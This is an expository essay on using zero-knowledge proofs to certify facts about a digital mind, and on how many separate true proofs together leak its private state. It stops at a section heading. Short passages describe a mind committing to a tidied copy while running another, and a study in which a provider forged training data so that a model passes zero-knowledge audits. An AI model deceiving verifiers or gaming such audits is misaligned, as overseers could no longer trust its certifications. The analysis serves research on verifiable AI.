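# What many separate proofs about one mind reveal together

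## What a proof about a mind gives away

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Engineers have since used such proofs in payments and voting, and in the last few years they have learned to produce them for the computations of large neural networks. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, so a computer can store, copy and compute on its state. Such a mind could therefore prove single facts about itself to people who have no reason to take its word, while keeping the rest of its state private.

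The verifier learns every proved statement in full. One statement may reveal very little, but a hundred, some chosen in light of earlier answers, may together reveal most of what the mind wanted to keep private. Cryptography does not settle how much they reveal, or whether a cap on total disclosure could prevent this.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A classroom example shows how a proof can convince without explaining. A colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If they match, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the man has good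 reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

He could also have written down every answer beforehand, since he knew each time whether he had swapped. Cryptographers base the definition of zero knowledge on that observation. A protocol is zero-knowledge if some efficient program, called the simulator, can produce a record of the whole exchange that the verifier cannot tell from a real one. The simulator receives the statement being proved but not the prover's secret.

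*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form for statements about computations. It writes the statement as a circuit C, a long chain of arithmetic operations with a public input x and a private input w. The private input is the witness, the data that makes the statement true. The prover claims to know a w for which C(x, w) = 0, and uses x and w to compute a proof π. The verifier runs a check on x and π that takes much less computation, and never receives w. For example, if the claim is that a network f with secret parameters θ returns the output ŷ on the input x, the circuit can compute f_θ(x) − ŷ, which is zero only when the claim is true. Here x and ŷ are public and θ is the witness.

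Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. In the ball game that probability is one in a million. Solberg (2026) puts the soundness error of *Sable*, a proof system for language models, at 2⁻¹⁰³ under the usual idealised model of hash functions.

Nothing described so far stops a prover from using different witnesses in different proofs. A commitment prevents this by publishing, in advance, a value that fixes the private data without revealing it. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) uses commitments to split the proof for one network into separate pieces. Neighbouring pieces share a commitment, so the outputs of one piece are provably the inputs to the next.

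### Proving something about a mind

The same parts fit together for a digital mind:

1. The mind, or whoever runs it, publishes a commitment c to its state s.
2. The mind and the questioner agree on a test T, a program that reads a state and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no.
3. The mind proves that it knows an s such that c is a commitment to s and T(s) = 1.

The commitment, the test and the result are public. The state is the witness.

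All of this assumes that the test measures the mental property it is supposed to measure. Soundness guarantees only that a particular program returned 1 on a particular set of numbers, not that the program measures honesty, loyalty, or whatever its designers named it after. Nobody has a test for loyalty that is reliable enough to trust this much. Assuming perfect tests doesn't weaken the argument about leakage, though, because the leak is worse when the information revealed is accurate.

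A proof can also show that a mind holds a state without showing that it runs that state. Song (2026) says explicitly that a proof in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving the replies of commercial language models, shows that the prover has a suitable record of the computation but leaves open which chip executed it. A mind could likewise commit to a tidied copy of itself and use a different copy for its work.

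An example makes the stakes easier to follow. Suppose that a digital mind has applied to manage a shared fund. It has three private contents:

- a reservation price, the lowest fee for which it would take the job, which is a whole number from 0 to 1,023;
- 1,000 attitudes, each a yes or a no (would it lend to an arms maker, would it sell at a loss to avoid a scandal, and so on);
- one hidden loyalty, to an outside party that it would favour if that party's interests clashed with the fund's.

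The fund's members want to know whether they can afford the applicant. An insurer cares about its attitude to risk, and a regulator about conflicts of interest. Each asks for a few narrow proofs and has some claim to an answer, but they can also share what they learn with one another.

### Why anyone would want such proofs

People often face the applicant's problem. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) use the term "mental proof" for an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about the mind of the person who performs it. When someone could gain by lying, their word alone has little credibility, even if they are honest. Reputation, social norms and legal punishment often restore credibility, but they are weak or missing in some places, and a newcomer has no reputation yet.

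Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe two mechanisms that fill the gap. One is costly signalling, in which a person does something that would not be worth doing unless the claim were true. The other is proof of knowledge, in which a person does something that would be nearly impossible without the knowledge. A sincere apology uses both. It takes effort, which shows that the relationship matters to the person apologising, and it has to describe the harm correctly, which shows that they have understood it.

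Both mechanisms require thinking to take effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo worry that AI removes the effort, so that a person can produce a detailed apology from a one-line prompt and the apology is no longer evidence of anything. The problem is presumably worse for a digital mind. It can compose a thousand moving apologies in the time a person needs for one, so an observer can learn almost nothing about it from its effort. Such a mind needs another kind of evidence if strangers are to believe it, and a proof about its committed state is the obvious candidate.

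In the abstract of a talk for DWeb Camp, *Making machines rage, love, and cry with cryptography*, Jason Morton starts from a theory that human emotions serve as commitment devices. On this theory, tears are a credible request for help, and anger commits a person to fight even when fighting is irrational. AIs find it harder to make their mental states and future conduct credible, and Morton suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could help them do so, though he doesn't give a construction. Future conduct is the harder of the two to prove, because a proof about an AI's current state guarantees its future behaviour only as far as that state determines it.

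Current demand is more modest. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a workshop, describes considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running, so that an auditor can tell whether outside evaluators tested that version. This interest doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds, but it supports the engineering that a proof about a mind would use.

### What the proofs cost in 2026

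Nearly all existing systems prove statements about outputs, namely that a particular committed network gave a particular reply to a particular input. A test on a mind's state could take the same form, by putting a question to the committed state, running it forward and checking the answer. The proof would then take about as much computation as a proof of any other reply of that length.

Four sets of figures published in 2026 give a sense of the range. Sanjaya and colleagues timed zkGPT, a system for small language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a timing for zkLLM, which handles somewhat larger ones. Solberg measured Sable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

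| System | Network | Proving speed | Cost relative to ordinary running | Hides the weights | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 147.7 s for 64 tokens, on a 192-core machine | about 1,560 times | yes | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s for one inference | no figure | yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU | 41 to 50 times | no | Solberg |
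| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | about 110 tokens per second, on one GPU | 72 to 94 times | yes | Help Net Security |

(A token is a word or a piece of one.) The relative overheads use different baselines, so the gap between the last two rows means less than it seems to. Solberg compares Sable with its own integer version of the model, while Anthropic compares FlashProve with a standard serving program on eight GPUs. Progress has still been quick. According to Anthropic's report, as relayed by Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model. Systems for proving how a model was trained are arriving too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters.

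FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, Infobae reports, and it proves the output of an integer version of the model, which can differ from what a normal server would return. By default, according to Solberg, each proof covers only the token that the model ranks as most likely to come next. Anthropic warns that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may differ in some details.

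Some designs need less computation, but they tend to achieve this by proving less or hiding less. Song's design checks a random sample of the computation, and at its default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* generates each opening in a fraction of a millisecond, but it reveals the activations and weights along the sampled paths to the client.

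*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a September survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "Requires R&D", a label for techniques roughly five to ten years from deployment. It found no major vendor that offered them. Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November. One prototype on an openly available model does not refute the rating, but it makes a wait closer to five years look more likely than one closer to ten.

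Falling proof prices both help and hurt the applicant. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token Sable proof at 6.4 cents of rented GPU time. At that price, proofs about each of its 1,000 attitudes would cost $64 in total. Sable does not hide its witness, and a system that did would presumably cost more, but it would still be unwise to rely on cost to limit the number of questions.

### What the proof leaves unprotected

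A proof can leak information in two ways. The first is protocol leakage, which is whatever the verifier learns beyond the statement because the protocol is flawed or misused. Sable leaks by design: each proof shows the verifier some values from the computation, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve may leak through timing, since the time a proof takes could depend on the weights. Song points to a subtler case, in which a failure to produce a proof reveals something about the hidden values it depends on. Better engineering can remove these faults.

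Statement leakage is what the verifier learns from the proved statements themselves, and no improvement to the protocol can reduce it. The definition of zero knowledge excludes it, because the simulator receives the statement as input. Sanjaya and colleagues include this exception when they describe the technique as protecting private data "beyond what is implied by the output alone".

Suppose that the applicant proves to the fund's members that its reservation price is below 512. The members learn that the price is in the lower half of the range, and nothing else about it. The insurer, which distrusts managers who work for too little, gets a proof that the price is at least 256. The first proof alone leaves 512 possible prices and the second leaves 768, but together they leave 256, and a handful of further questions of the same kind would determine the exact figure. Similarly, a proof that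 exactly 612 of the 1,000 attitudes are yes reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But if somebody else obtains a proof that exactly 611 are yes when attitude 417 is left out, the two proofs together show that attitude 417 is a yes. And if the questioners already know that the hidden loyalty is to one of ten banks, nine proofs, each ruling out a different bank, identify the tenth.

Nobody broke a proof in any of these cases. The commitment even helped the questioners, who could safely combine the answers because they knew all of them concerned the same state. If the applicant had only asserted these things, the members and the insurer would have had to allow for a lie among the answers.

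Cryptography lets people compute a function of private data and protects whatever the function does not reveal, but it does not determine which functions are safe to reveal. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim made this point about databases in 2003, in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy*, and went on to show how far many answers together can expose the records behind them. In the applicant's case, the function that matters is the full collection of statements it ends up proving, and no one chooses that collection as a whole. The members pick some of the statements, the insurer and the regulator pick the rest, and each may see only their own part.

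## What cryptography guarantees when proofs are repeated

The applicant for the fund expects many questions, so it needs to know whether a protocol that is safe to run once is still safe the hundredth time. Cryptographers have largely answered this question about protocol leakage. The answer depends on whether the proofs run one after another or overlap, and on whether anyone can restart the prover.

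### What the simulator has to do

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff define zero knowledge using a simulator, a program that fakes a record of the exchange without the prover's secret. Let x be a true statement and P the prover. For every efficient verifier V\*, including one that breaks the rules and sends arbitrary messages, there must be an efficient simulator that takes only x and produces records that no efficient test can distinguish from records of V\* interacting with P. "Efficient" means running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of x.

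Suppose that V\* could work out attitude 417 from its conversation with the applicant. It could then run the simulator and work out attitude 417 from the fake record, because otherwise it would have a test that separates fake records from real ones, and the definition rules out such tests. So the conversation gave V\* nothing that it couldn't have computed from x alone. Goldreich and Krawczyk (1990), in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, compare a zero-knowledge proof to "an answer of a trusted oracle", which would tell V\* only that the statement is true.

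### One proof after another

The original definition of zero knowledge does not guarantee that even two proofs in a row reveal nothing extra. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved this by constructing a counterexample. Their protocol uses a set of passwords that no efficient program can find, although a randomly chosen password looks like any other random string. The verifier first sends a random string. If the string is a password, the prover reveals a secret that is hard to compute. Otherwise, the prover sends back a random password. A dishonest verifier can then send that password in the second proof and learn the secret.

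A single run is harmless. The verifier has no password to send, and the one it receives looks like noise, so a simulator can send noise instead. In a second run, the verifier starts by sending the password it received in the first and gets the secret. The protocol meets the original definition, although nobody would build it for use and its prover needs unlimited computing power.

The definition fails because it assumes that the verifier starts out knowing only x. Goldreich and Oren (1994) fixed this in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* by giving the verifier an auxiliary input y, which can be anything, including transcripts of earlier proofs, a tip from the insurer or a stolen file. The simulator receives the same y, and its records must be indistinguishable from real ones whatever y contains.

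With that change they could prove a sequential composition theorem. Take k proofs of the statements x₁ to xₖ, with simulators M₁ to Mₖ, and let h₀ be whatever the verifier knows at the start. The simulator for the whole series runs

h₁ = M₁(x₁, h₀), h₂ = M₂(x₂, h₁), …, hₖ = Mₖ(xₖ, hₖ₋₁),

so that each stage takes the fake history so far as its auxiliary input. To check that the final record passes for real, replace the fake stages with real ones, one at a time. This gives k + 1 kinds of record, from all fake to all real. A test that separated the two ends would have to separate some pair of neighbours. But neighbours differ in one stage only, so the test would expose that stage's simulator, which by assumption nobody can expose.

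The statements can differ from stage to stage, so a series of such proofs reveals only that x₁, x₂ and all the others are true. The theorem holds for any fixed number of proofs. It also holds for a growing number if they all use protocols from a finite set, as they would if an applicant used one proof system throughout. The theorem assumes that the list of statements is fixed in advance. If each question could depend on earlier answers, the simulator would need to send each one to the trusted oracle as it came up, and the same chain of simulators should then work.

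Goldreich and Oren argued that every zero-knowledge proof known at the time already satisfied the stronger definition, because each came with a single simulator that worked on any verifier without access to its internal workings. They showed that such a simulator, called a black-box simulator, guarantees safety with auxiliary input.

### Several proofs at once

The fund's members and the insurer may run their proofs at the same time, which makes the proofs harder to protect. Goldreich and Krawczyk found two protocols that are each safe under the auxiliary-input definition but leak information when run in parallel.

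Imagine two clerks at an enormous wall of lockers. The first names a locker at random and promises a secret to any visitor who produces its key. The second gives each visitor the key to any one locker they name. A visitor can't get the secret by seeing only one clerk, because the first gives out no keys and the second doesn't have the secret. Seeing one after the other doesn't help either. A visitor who starts with the first clerk can't get the key before that clerk closes, and one who starts with the second has to choose a key before knowing which locker the first will name. But a visitor who deals with both at once can get the locker number from the first clerk, ask the second for that key, and exchange it for the secret while the first is still waiting.

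This prover, too, needs unlimited computing power, which no digital mind has. But *Composition of zero-knowledge proofs with efficient provers* shows that, if secure key agreement is possible, some protocols with efficient provers also stop being zero-knowledge when two copies run in parallel.

More natural protocols can be hard to simulate when many rounds run in parallel. In many of these protocols, the prover sends a sealed message, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover answers it. A simulator has no witness, so it can prepare a message that lets it answer only one challenge. It guesses which challenge will come, and if it guesses wrong, it rewinds the verifier and tries again. With a one-bit challenge this takes two tries on average, so twenty rounds in sequence take about forty. If the twenty rounds run in parallel, the simulator has to guess all twenty bits at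 once, which takes about a million tries. For a hundred parallel rounds, the method is infeasible.

Goldreich and Krawczyk showed that no black-box simulator works for three-message protocols of this kind, except for statements that the verifier could have checked without help. The parallel versions may still leak nothing, but the standard way of proving this is unavailable, and an applicant whose whole mind is at stake would presumably want a proof.

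Concurrent zero knowledge covers the general case. In *On Concurrent and Resettable Zero-Knowledge Proofs for NP*, Kilian, Petrank and Richardson model it with one adversary who controls all the verifiers and decides when each message arrives, while the prover's separate sessions do not coordinate. This model fairly accurately describes an applicant whose questioners talk to each other. The obvious simulator can take exponential time here, because rewinding one session undoes the simulator's work in every session nested inside it.

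Kilian and colleagues solve this problem by adding a preamble. The verifier first commits to a list of random strings. In each round of the preamble, the prover commits to a guess at the next string, and the verifier then opens that string. Afterwards, the prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that either the original statement is true or one of its guesses was right. A real prover almost never guesses right, so the proof is still convincing. A simulator, however, can look at an opened string, rewind the verifier and commit to that string as its guess. It needs only one success per session, and given enough rounds the adversary cannot prevent every success by interleaving sessions. Kilian and colleagues proved that this works if the number of rounds grows even slightly faster than log² k, where the security parameter k sets the strength of the cryptography. They left open whether fewer rounds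 would suffice, though any concurrent protocol with a black-box simulator needs at least roughly log k rounds.

Non-interactive systems avoid the problem of interleaving because the prover computes the challenges itself, by hashing its own messages, and the verifier sends nothing. But the argument that these systems are secure usually depends on treating the hash function as ideal.

### When someone can restore the prover

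Zero-knowledge proofs depend on the prover's random choices. Goldreich and Oren proved that a prover with no randomness can give zero-knowledge proofs only of statements that the verifier could have checked alone. Unlike a person, a digital mind can be made to repeat its random choices. If a snapshot of its state includes the state of its random number generator, a mind restored from that snapshot will make the same choices again.

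The danger is easy to see in Schnorr's protocol, where a prover shows that it knows a secret number x. Everyone knows a number g and the value y = gˣ. Here c and s are Schnorr's challenge and response, not the mind's commitment and state.

1. The prover picks a random r and sends R = gʳ.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c.
3. The prover replies with s = r + c·x, computed modulo q, the number of distinct powers of g.
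4. The verifier checks that gˢ = R·yᶜ.

A small example uses powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps, so q = 11. If x = 7, then y = 13, and if r = 3, then R = 8. For a challenge of 2, the response is 3 + 2·7 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. The check passes because 2⁶ and 8·13² both leave a remainder of 18 when divided by 23.

The response alone doesn't reveal x, because it is one equation with two unknowns, x and r. CoCalc's *Break*, a teaching notebook, compares r to a one-time pad, a random key that hides a message perfectly as long as nobody uses it twice.

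Now suppose that somebody restores the prover to the moment just after it picked r. It sends R = 8 again. This time the verifier's challenge is 5, and the response is 3 + 5·7 = 38, or 5 modulo 11. The verifier has two equations:

s₁ = r + c₁·x
s₂ = r + c₂·x

Subtracting removes r and leaves x = (s₁ − s₂)/(c₁ − c₂) = (6 − 5)/(2 − 5) = 1/(−3). Modulo 11, −3 is the same as 8, and 8·7 = 56 = 5·11 + 1, so 1/8 is 7 and x = 7. The two runs together reveal the secret, though either one alone would have been safe. Real systems use numbers hundreds of bits long, but the algebra is the same.

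Other zero-knowledge protocols share the weakness of Schnorr's protocol. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable zero-knowledge (extended abstract)*, observed that every zero-knowledge protocol known until then was "trivially breakable" by a verifier who could reset the prover and force it to reuse its randomness. For proofs of knowledge, the weakness follows from the definition. A prover counts as knowing a witness if some efficient program could extract the witness by running the prover, rewinding it and running it again. A verifier who can restore snapshots of the prover can run that program and so extract the witness. Bellare and colleagues (2001) studied the same attack on identification protocols, allowing the attacker to interact with several instances of the prover at once and reset each at will.

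The applicant has more to lose than the owner of a Schnorr key, because its witness is its entire state. The construction described earlier has it prove that it *knows* a state that passes the test. A questioner who could reset it could learn the price, the 1,000 attitudes and the hidden loyalty from one question about its reservation price.

The attack matters when someone can restart the mind but not look inside it, such as a hosting company that stores it encrypted. It can also happen by accident if an operator restores the applicant after a crash, the applicant answers the insurer with the r it had already used for the members, and the insurer and members compare the answers they received. Two copies started from one snapshot run the same risk, which is a separate issue from whether they should share a disclosure budget. Non-interactive proofs reduce the risk but don't remove it, because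 if the restored mind proves a *different* statement with the same r, the hash gives a different challenge and the subtraction still works.

Canetti and colleagues called a protocol resettable zero-knowledge if it remains zero-knowledge even when the verifier can reset the prover and make it reuse the same randomness. They had smart cards in mind. *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (1999), an earlier report of the work, notes that ordinary cards are resettable and so could not safely run the classical protocols.

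The remedy in the version by Kilian and colleagues requires the verifier to commit at the start to every challenge it will send. If a later challenge doesn't match, the prover stops. The verifier could still restore the prover and commit to different challenges, so the prover also computes its random choices from the verifier's opening commitments, using a secret key. A second run with the same commitments must use the same challenges and so repeats the first, while different commitments change the prover's randomness, so the old responses don't help the verifier. In the toy example, the verifier would have to commit to the challenge 5 in advance, and the prover would then use a new r.

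These precautions need at most roughly log² k rounds, about as many as Kilian and colleagues' concurrent protocol. For a mind on an ordinary server, a simpler fix is to draw fresh randomness from hardware after every restore. This works as long as whoever restores the mind doesn't control the hardware.

### What the form of a statement reveals

Even a flawless protocol makes the statement being proved public. A statement about a computation includes the circuit that checks the computation, and the circuit's size and shape can reveal information.

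Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) met this problem in *Cheesecloth* when they built a compiler for proving that a program has a security flaw without revealing the flaw. A circuit has no loops, so earlier compilers wrote each loop out a fixed number of times, and the verifier could read that number off the circuit. If the number was chosen to fit the secret exploit, it reveals something about the exploit. Similarly, suppose the applicant proves that none of its outside contacts is an arms maker. If the circuit checks 37 entries, the regulator learns that the applicant has at most 37 contacts, and a later proof with 38 entries suggests that it has made a new one.

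*Cheesecloth* instead assembles the record of a program's execution from short segments. The verifier knows which instructions each segment covers but not the path the program took through them. Cuéllar and colleagues used this method to prove that older versions of three real programs had vulnerabilities, including the Heartbleed flaw in the OpenSSL library.

Hiding the size of a computation usually means padding it up to a generous bound, which makes proving slower. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives protocols for proving, among other things, that someone has a strategy that wins a game whatever the opponent does. One of its examples is a company selling an AI-made plan that has to work from any starting point. A prover might be tempted to disclose how large its strategy is, because it can then use a method that cut the proving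 time by a factor of 200 in some cases. But the size of a mind's plan is a fact about how it thinks, and the mind may not want to reveal that for a faster proof.

Anything the circuit's size reveals counts as statement leakage under the definition, because the simulator receives the circuit as part of the statement. Engineers can reduce this kind of statement leakage by fixing a standard circuit size before anyone looks at the private data, but they can do little about the other kinds.

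### Proofs that somebody keeps

Most of the guarantees so far hold against verifiers with limited computing power, but a verifier can store a proof and attack it later with a better computer. In the toy version of Schnorr's protocol, anyone can find x by trying 11 exponents. Today's computers cannot find x at real sizes, but a large quantum computer could.

A commitment cannot both hide a state perfectly and bind the prover to it perfectly. If only one state fits the published value, someone with unlimited computing power can find it by trying them all. If many states fit, an attacker learns nothing from that search, but a prover with unlimited power could later open the commitment to a different state. Designers have to choose whether hiding or binding depends on a computational assumption. In Kilian and colleagues' protocol, the commitments bind the prover perfectly but hide the state only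 computationally, so in principle someone with enough computing power could eventually open an archive of them.

The applicant should prefer a protocol that hides the witness perfectly and depends on computational limits only for soundness. Cryptographers can build such protocols. A forged proof does harm only if someone can forge it while people still rely on it, but a secret needs protection for as long as it matters, which could be centuries for a mind that runs that long.

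This choice makes it harder to protect against resets. If many states fit the commitment, a suitable one almost certainly exists, so proving that it exists is not enough. The mind has to prove that it knows such a state, and under the standard definition of such a proof, a verifier who can reset the mind can extract the state. An applicant that wants its secrets to outlast today's cryptography should therefore make very sure it never reuses its randomness.

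### Why honest answers need fresh questions

The questioner also faces a risk, because the applicant may pass the test without having the property. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk in schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify machine-learning models. The attacker is the company that supplies the model. It sees the audit data before committing to a model, and forges training data so that a model honestly trained on the forged data will pass. In one experiment, the attacker could certify a model with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not detect the forgery. Luck and colleagues judged six of nine recently published schemes to be at least partly vulnerable.

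The researchers say they did not break the cryptography. Every proof was correct, and the model did score 99% on the test data. The problem was that the provider could shape the model to fit that data. They propose making the test data independent of both the model and its training data, and they think audits that reuse test data are unlikely to be secure if the provider learns much of it.

This advice has a drawback for the applicant. An insurer that asks the same twenty questions every year learns little that is new, but the applicant can prepare for them. If the insurer follows the advice and draws new questions each time, each true answer is better evidence of what the applicant is like, but it also adds another statement to the collection.

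None of the protections in this section, including auxiliary inputs, preambles and fresh randomness, make the collection of proved statements less revealing. ZKProof (2019), an open effort to standardise zero-knowledge proofs, gives the example of a customer who proves that they are at least 18 without showing their date of birth. If the same customer proved on Monday that they were under 18, to get a youth ticket, and proves on Tuesday that they are at least 18, anyone who sees both proofs can work out their date of birth. The guarantee that Goldreich and Oren proved still holds, because that person learns only the two statements and what follows from them.

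## How much many true answers can rebuild

The customer with the youth ticket gave away a date of birth in two proofs. Each answer rules out only so many possibilities, which limits how much a questioner could learn from two hundred proofs, or two thousand. How much they learn also depends on which questions they may ask. Work on databases shows that even vague answers can let someone rebuild most of a large set of secrets.

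### Counting bits

A true statement reveals more if the questioner thought it unlikely. If the questioner gave it probability p, it conveys log₂(1/p) bits. If every reservation price is equally likely initially, the earlier proof that the price is below 512 conveys one bit, and the proof that it is at least 256 then conveys another. Together, the proofs narrow the possible prices from 1,024 to 256.

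The sum also works when statements convey unequal amounts. If the applicant's hidden loyalty is to one of ten banks, a proof that rules out the first bank conveys only 0.15 bits, because the questioner already thought there was a 90% chance that it wasn't that bank. The ninth proof decides between the last two banks and conveys a full bit. Together, the nine proofs convey log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, exactly as much as a single proof that names the bank.

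A yes-or-no question conveys at most one bit on average. If the probability of a yes is p, the average is

p·log₂(1/p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p)),

which is largest when p is 1/2. A yes to "Is your price 700?" would convey ten bits, but it comes up only once in 1,024 times, and the average is about 0.01 bits. The same limit applies to every later question, given the answers so far. T questions therefore convey at most T bits on average, even if the questioner chooses each one in light of the earlier answers.

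A related limit applies to guessing. In *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making cryptographic keys from fingerprints and other imprecise data, Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) proved that a message with at most 2ᵀ possible values multiplies the average chance of guessing a secret by at most 2ᵀ. A series of T yes-or-no answers is such a message. Before any answers, the best guess is the most likely secret, which is right with probability g. Afterwards, the questioner has a best guess for each of the 2ᵀ possible series. The probability that a given series occurs and its guess is right is at most g, because no secret had a probability above g before the answers. Adding these probabilities over all the series gives at most 2ᵀ·g. After three questions, then, the average chance of guessing the applicant's price is at most 8 in 1,024.

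An average of the remaining uncertainty can hide a high chance of a correct guess, though. Dodis and colleagues give the example of a message that reveals all of a 1,000-bit secret half of the time and none of it the other half. The average remaining uncertainty is 500 bits, but a guesser succeeds slightly more than half of the time. Capping the questioner's average chance of guessing correctly would guard against this danger, but a disclosure budget counted in average bits would not.

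### A small secret in a large mind

The number of proofs needed to rebuild a whole mind is reassuringly large. Llama 4 Maverick, the network used to test FlashProve, has 400 billion parameters, which take up 6.4 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Collecting that many bits from perfectly chosen yes-or-no proofs, at one per second, would take about 200,000 years and cost about $410 billion at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof. A network stores at most as much information as its file size, and many of the bits may be redundant. But even if only one bit in a hundred mattered, collecting those bits would take about 2,000 years.

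The applicant's secrets contain much less information. Specifying its price takes ten bits, and identifying which of eight billion people it is loyal to takes 33. So 43 well-chosen proofs could reveal both while leaving almost everything else in the mind private.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) draws the same distinction for data sets. It shows that a short output limits how much an analyst can learn about the data overall, but it does not protect any one person in the data, because even a few bits may reveal too much about that person. Likewise, a cap on the total number of bits would do little to protect the applicant's most sensitive secrets, which would need their own caps.

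The 1,000 attitudes are an intermediate case. Suppose that each is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. Any one guess at the whole set matches only about 2⁷¹⁷ of these sets on at least 800 attitudes. To be sure of getting 800 right, the questioner needs at least 2²⁸³ different guesses to choose from, and choosing among them takes at least 283 yes-or-no answers. With 100 answers, nobody could guarantee getting more than about 680 right, compared with about 500 for blind guessing. The questioner could still use all 100 answers on the attitudes that interest them most.

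### Choosing questions in advance

The members can always find the applicant's price with ten questions by repeatedly halving the range. They first ask whether it is below 512, then whether it is below 256 or below 768, depending on the answer. If they had to submit all their thresholds in advance, they would need 1,023, because each pair of neighbouring prices needs its own threshold. For example, only the question "Is it below 701?" separates 700 from 701.

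This advantage disappears if the members can ask about any set of prices. They can then find the price with ten questions, all fixed in advance, by treating it as a ten-digit binary number and asking whether each digit is a 1. Asking about the last digit is the same as asking whether the price is odd, which sounds even more harmless than asking about a threshold.

Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, worked out how far adaptive questions can outperform fixed ones. When answers are always exact, as proved answers are, a fixed list that includes every question an adaptive plan might ask reveals at least as much as the plan does. The halving plan might ask about any of 1,023 thresholds, but it asks about only ten for any one price.

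The gap can be just as large with other secrets. In one of their examples, one of N envelopes contains a secret, and each of the others contains a slip with the number of the right envelope. Someone who can read a slip before choosing the next envelope needs to open two at most, while someone who has to choose the whole set in advance may need to open nearly all N.

With unlimited questions, both approaches eventually reveal the same amount. Two states stay indistinguishable only if they give the same answers to every permitted question. If the applicant allows questions only about thresholds that are multiples of 64, people can never narrow the price to fewer than 64 values, no matter how many of them ask or how cleverly. Such a restriction protects the price without anyone counting the questions.

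It can be hard to tell whether a set of permitted questions is safe. Boreale and Pampaloni proved that, for systems with a compact description and a huge number of possible questions, deciding whether even one question leaks anything is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In their proof, a secret bit affects the answer only when the question is a solution to a logical puzzle. Finding a leaky question is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. A mind that let people submit any program as a test would face the same difficulty.

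### Facts that nobody asked about

Answers can also reveal things that nobody asked about. Boreale and Pampaloni describe an attacker with a table of ten hospital patients listing each one's ZIP code, age, discharge date and disease, but no names. The attacker wants to know John Doe's disease and can ask the hospital for any of his other details. With all three permitted answers, the attacker could identify the exact record for six of the ten patients and narrow the other four down to two records each. Even with a limit of two questions per patient, one adaptive plan raises the chance of picking the right record from 10% to 60%, or to 53% if the hospital randomly shifts ages by up to a year.

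The attack works because the table shows which facts go together. Someone who has studied many digital minds would have a similar table and could use the applicant's answers on one subject to predict its views on another.

Suppose, as a simple model, that half of all minds like the applicant are cautious and half are bold, and that each of 100 attitudes to risk matches a mind's temperament nine times out of ten. The insurer asks about three of these attitudes and gets the cautious answer each time. The odds are now 729 to 1 that the applicant is cautious. The insurer can predict each of the other 97 attitudes with nearly 90% accuracy, so it expects to get about 87 right, up from 48 or 49 before the proofs.

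The result is consistent with the limit on guessing. Three questions could in principle raise the chance of guessing all 97 attitudes correctly by a factor of eight, but here it only doubles, from about 1 in 55,000 to 1 in 27,500. The limit applies to guessing the whole set, though, which the insurer doesn't need to do. It can set a premium with 87 correct predictions and ten wrong ones, although the applicant may object to a premium based partly on wrong predictions.

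How closely a digital mind's attitudes would fit together is an empirical question. If they are closely correlated, a budget that tracks only the attitudes people ask about will underestimate the leak. Correlation also makes differential privacy harder to interpret. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) treats the general problem as measuring how much released data reveal about correlated secrets. It allows the adversary any number of guesses, which makes sense when wrong guesses do the adversary little harm. For instance, a rival who has narrowed the applicant's loyalty down to three banks could approach all three.

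Correlation also affects what should count as reconstruction. *Data Reconstruction* (2024) points out that researchers have used several definitions, depending on the context. If the applicant's attitudes are as random as coin tosses, a questioner who gets 800 of 1,000 right has learned a lot. But if most minds share most attitudes, somebody who never spoke to the applicant might also get 800 right, and the proofs would have added nothing.

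### Rebuilding attitudes from rough totals

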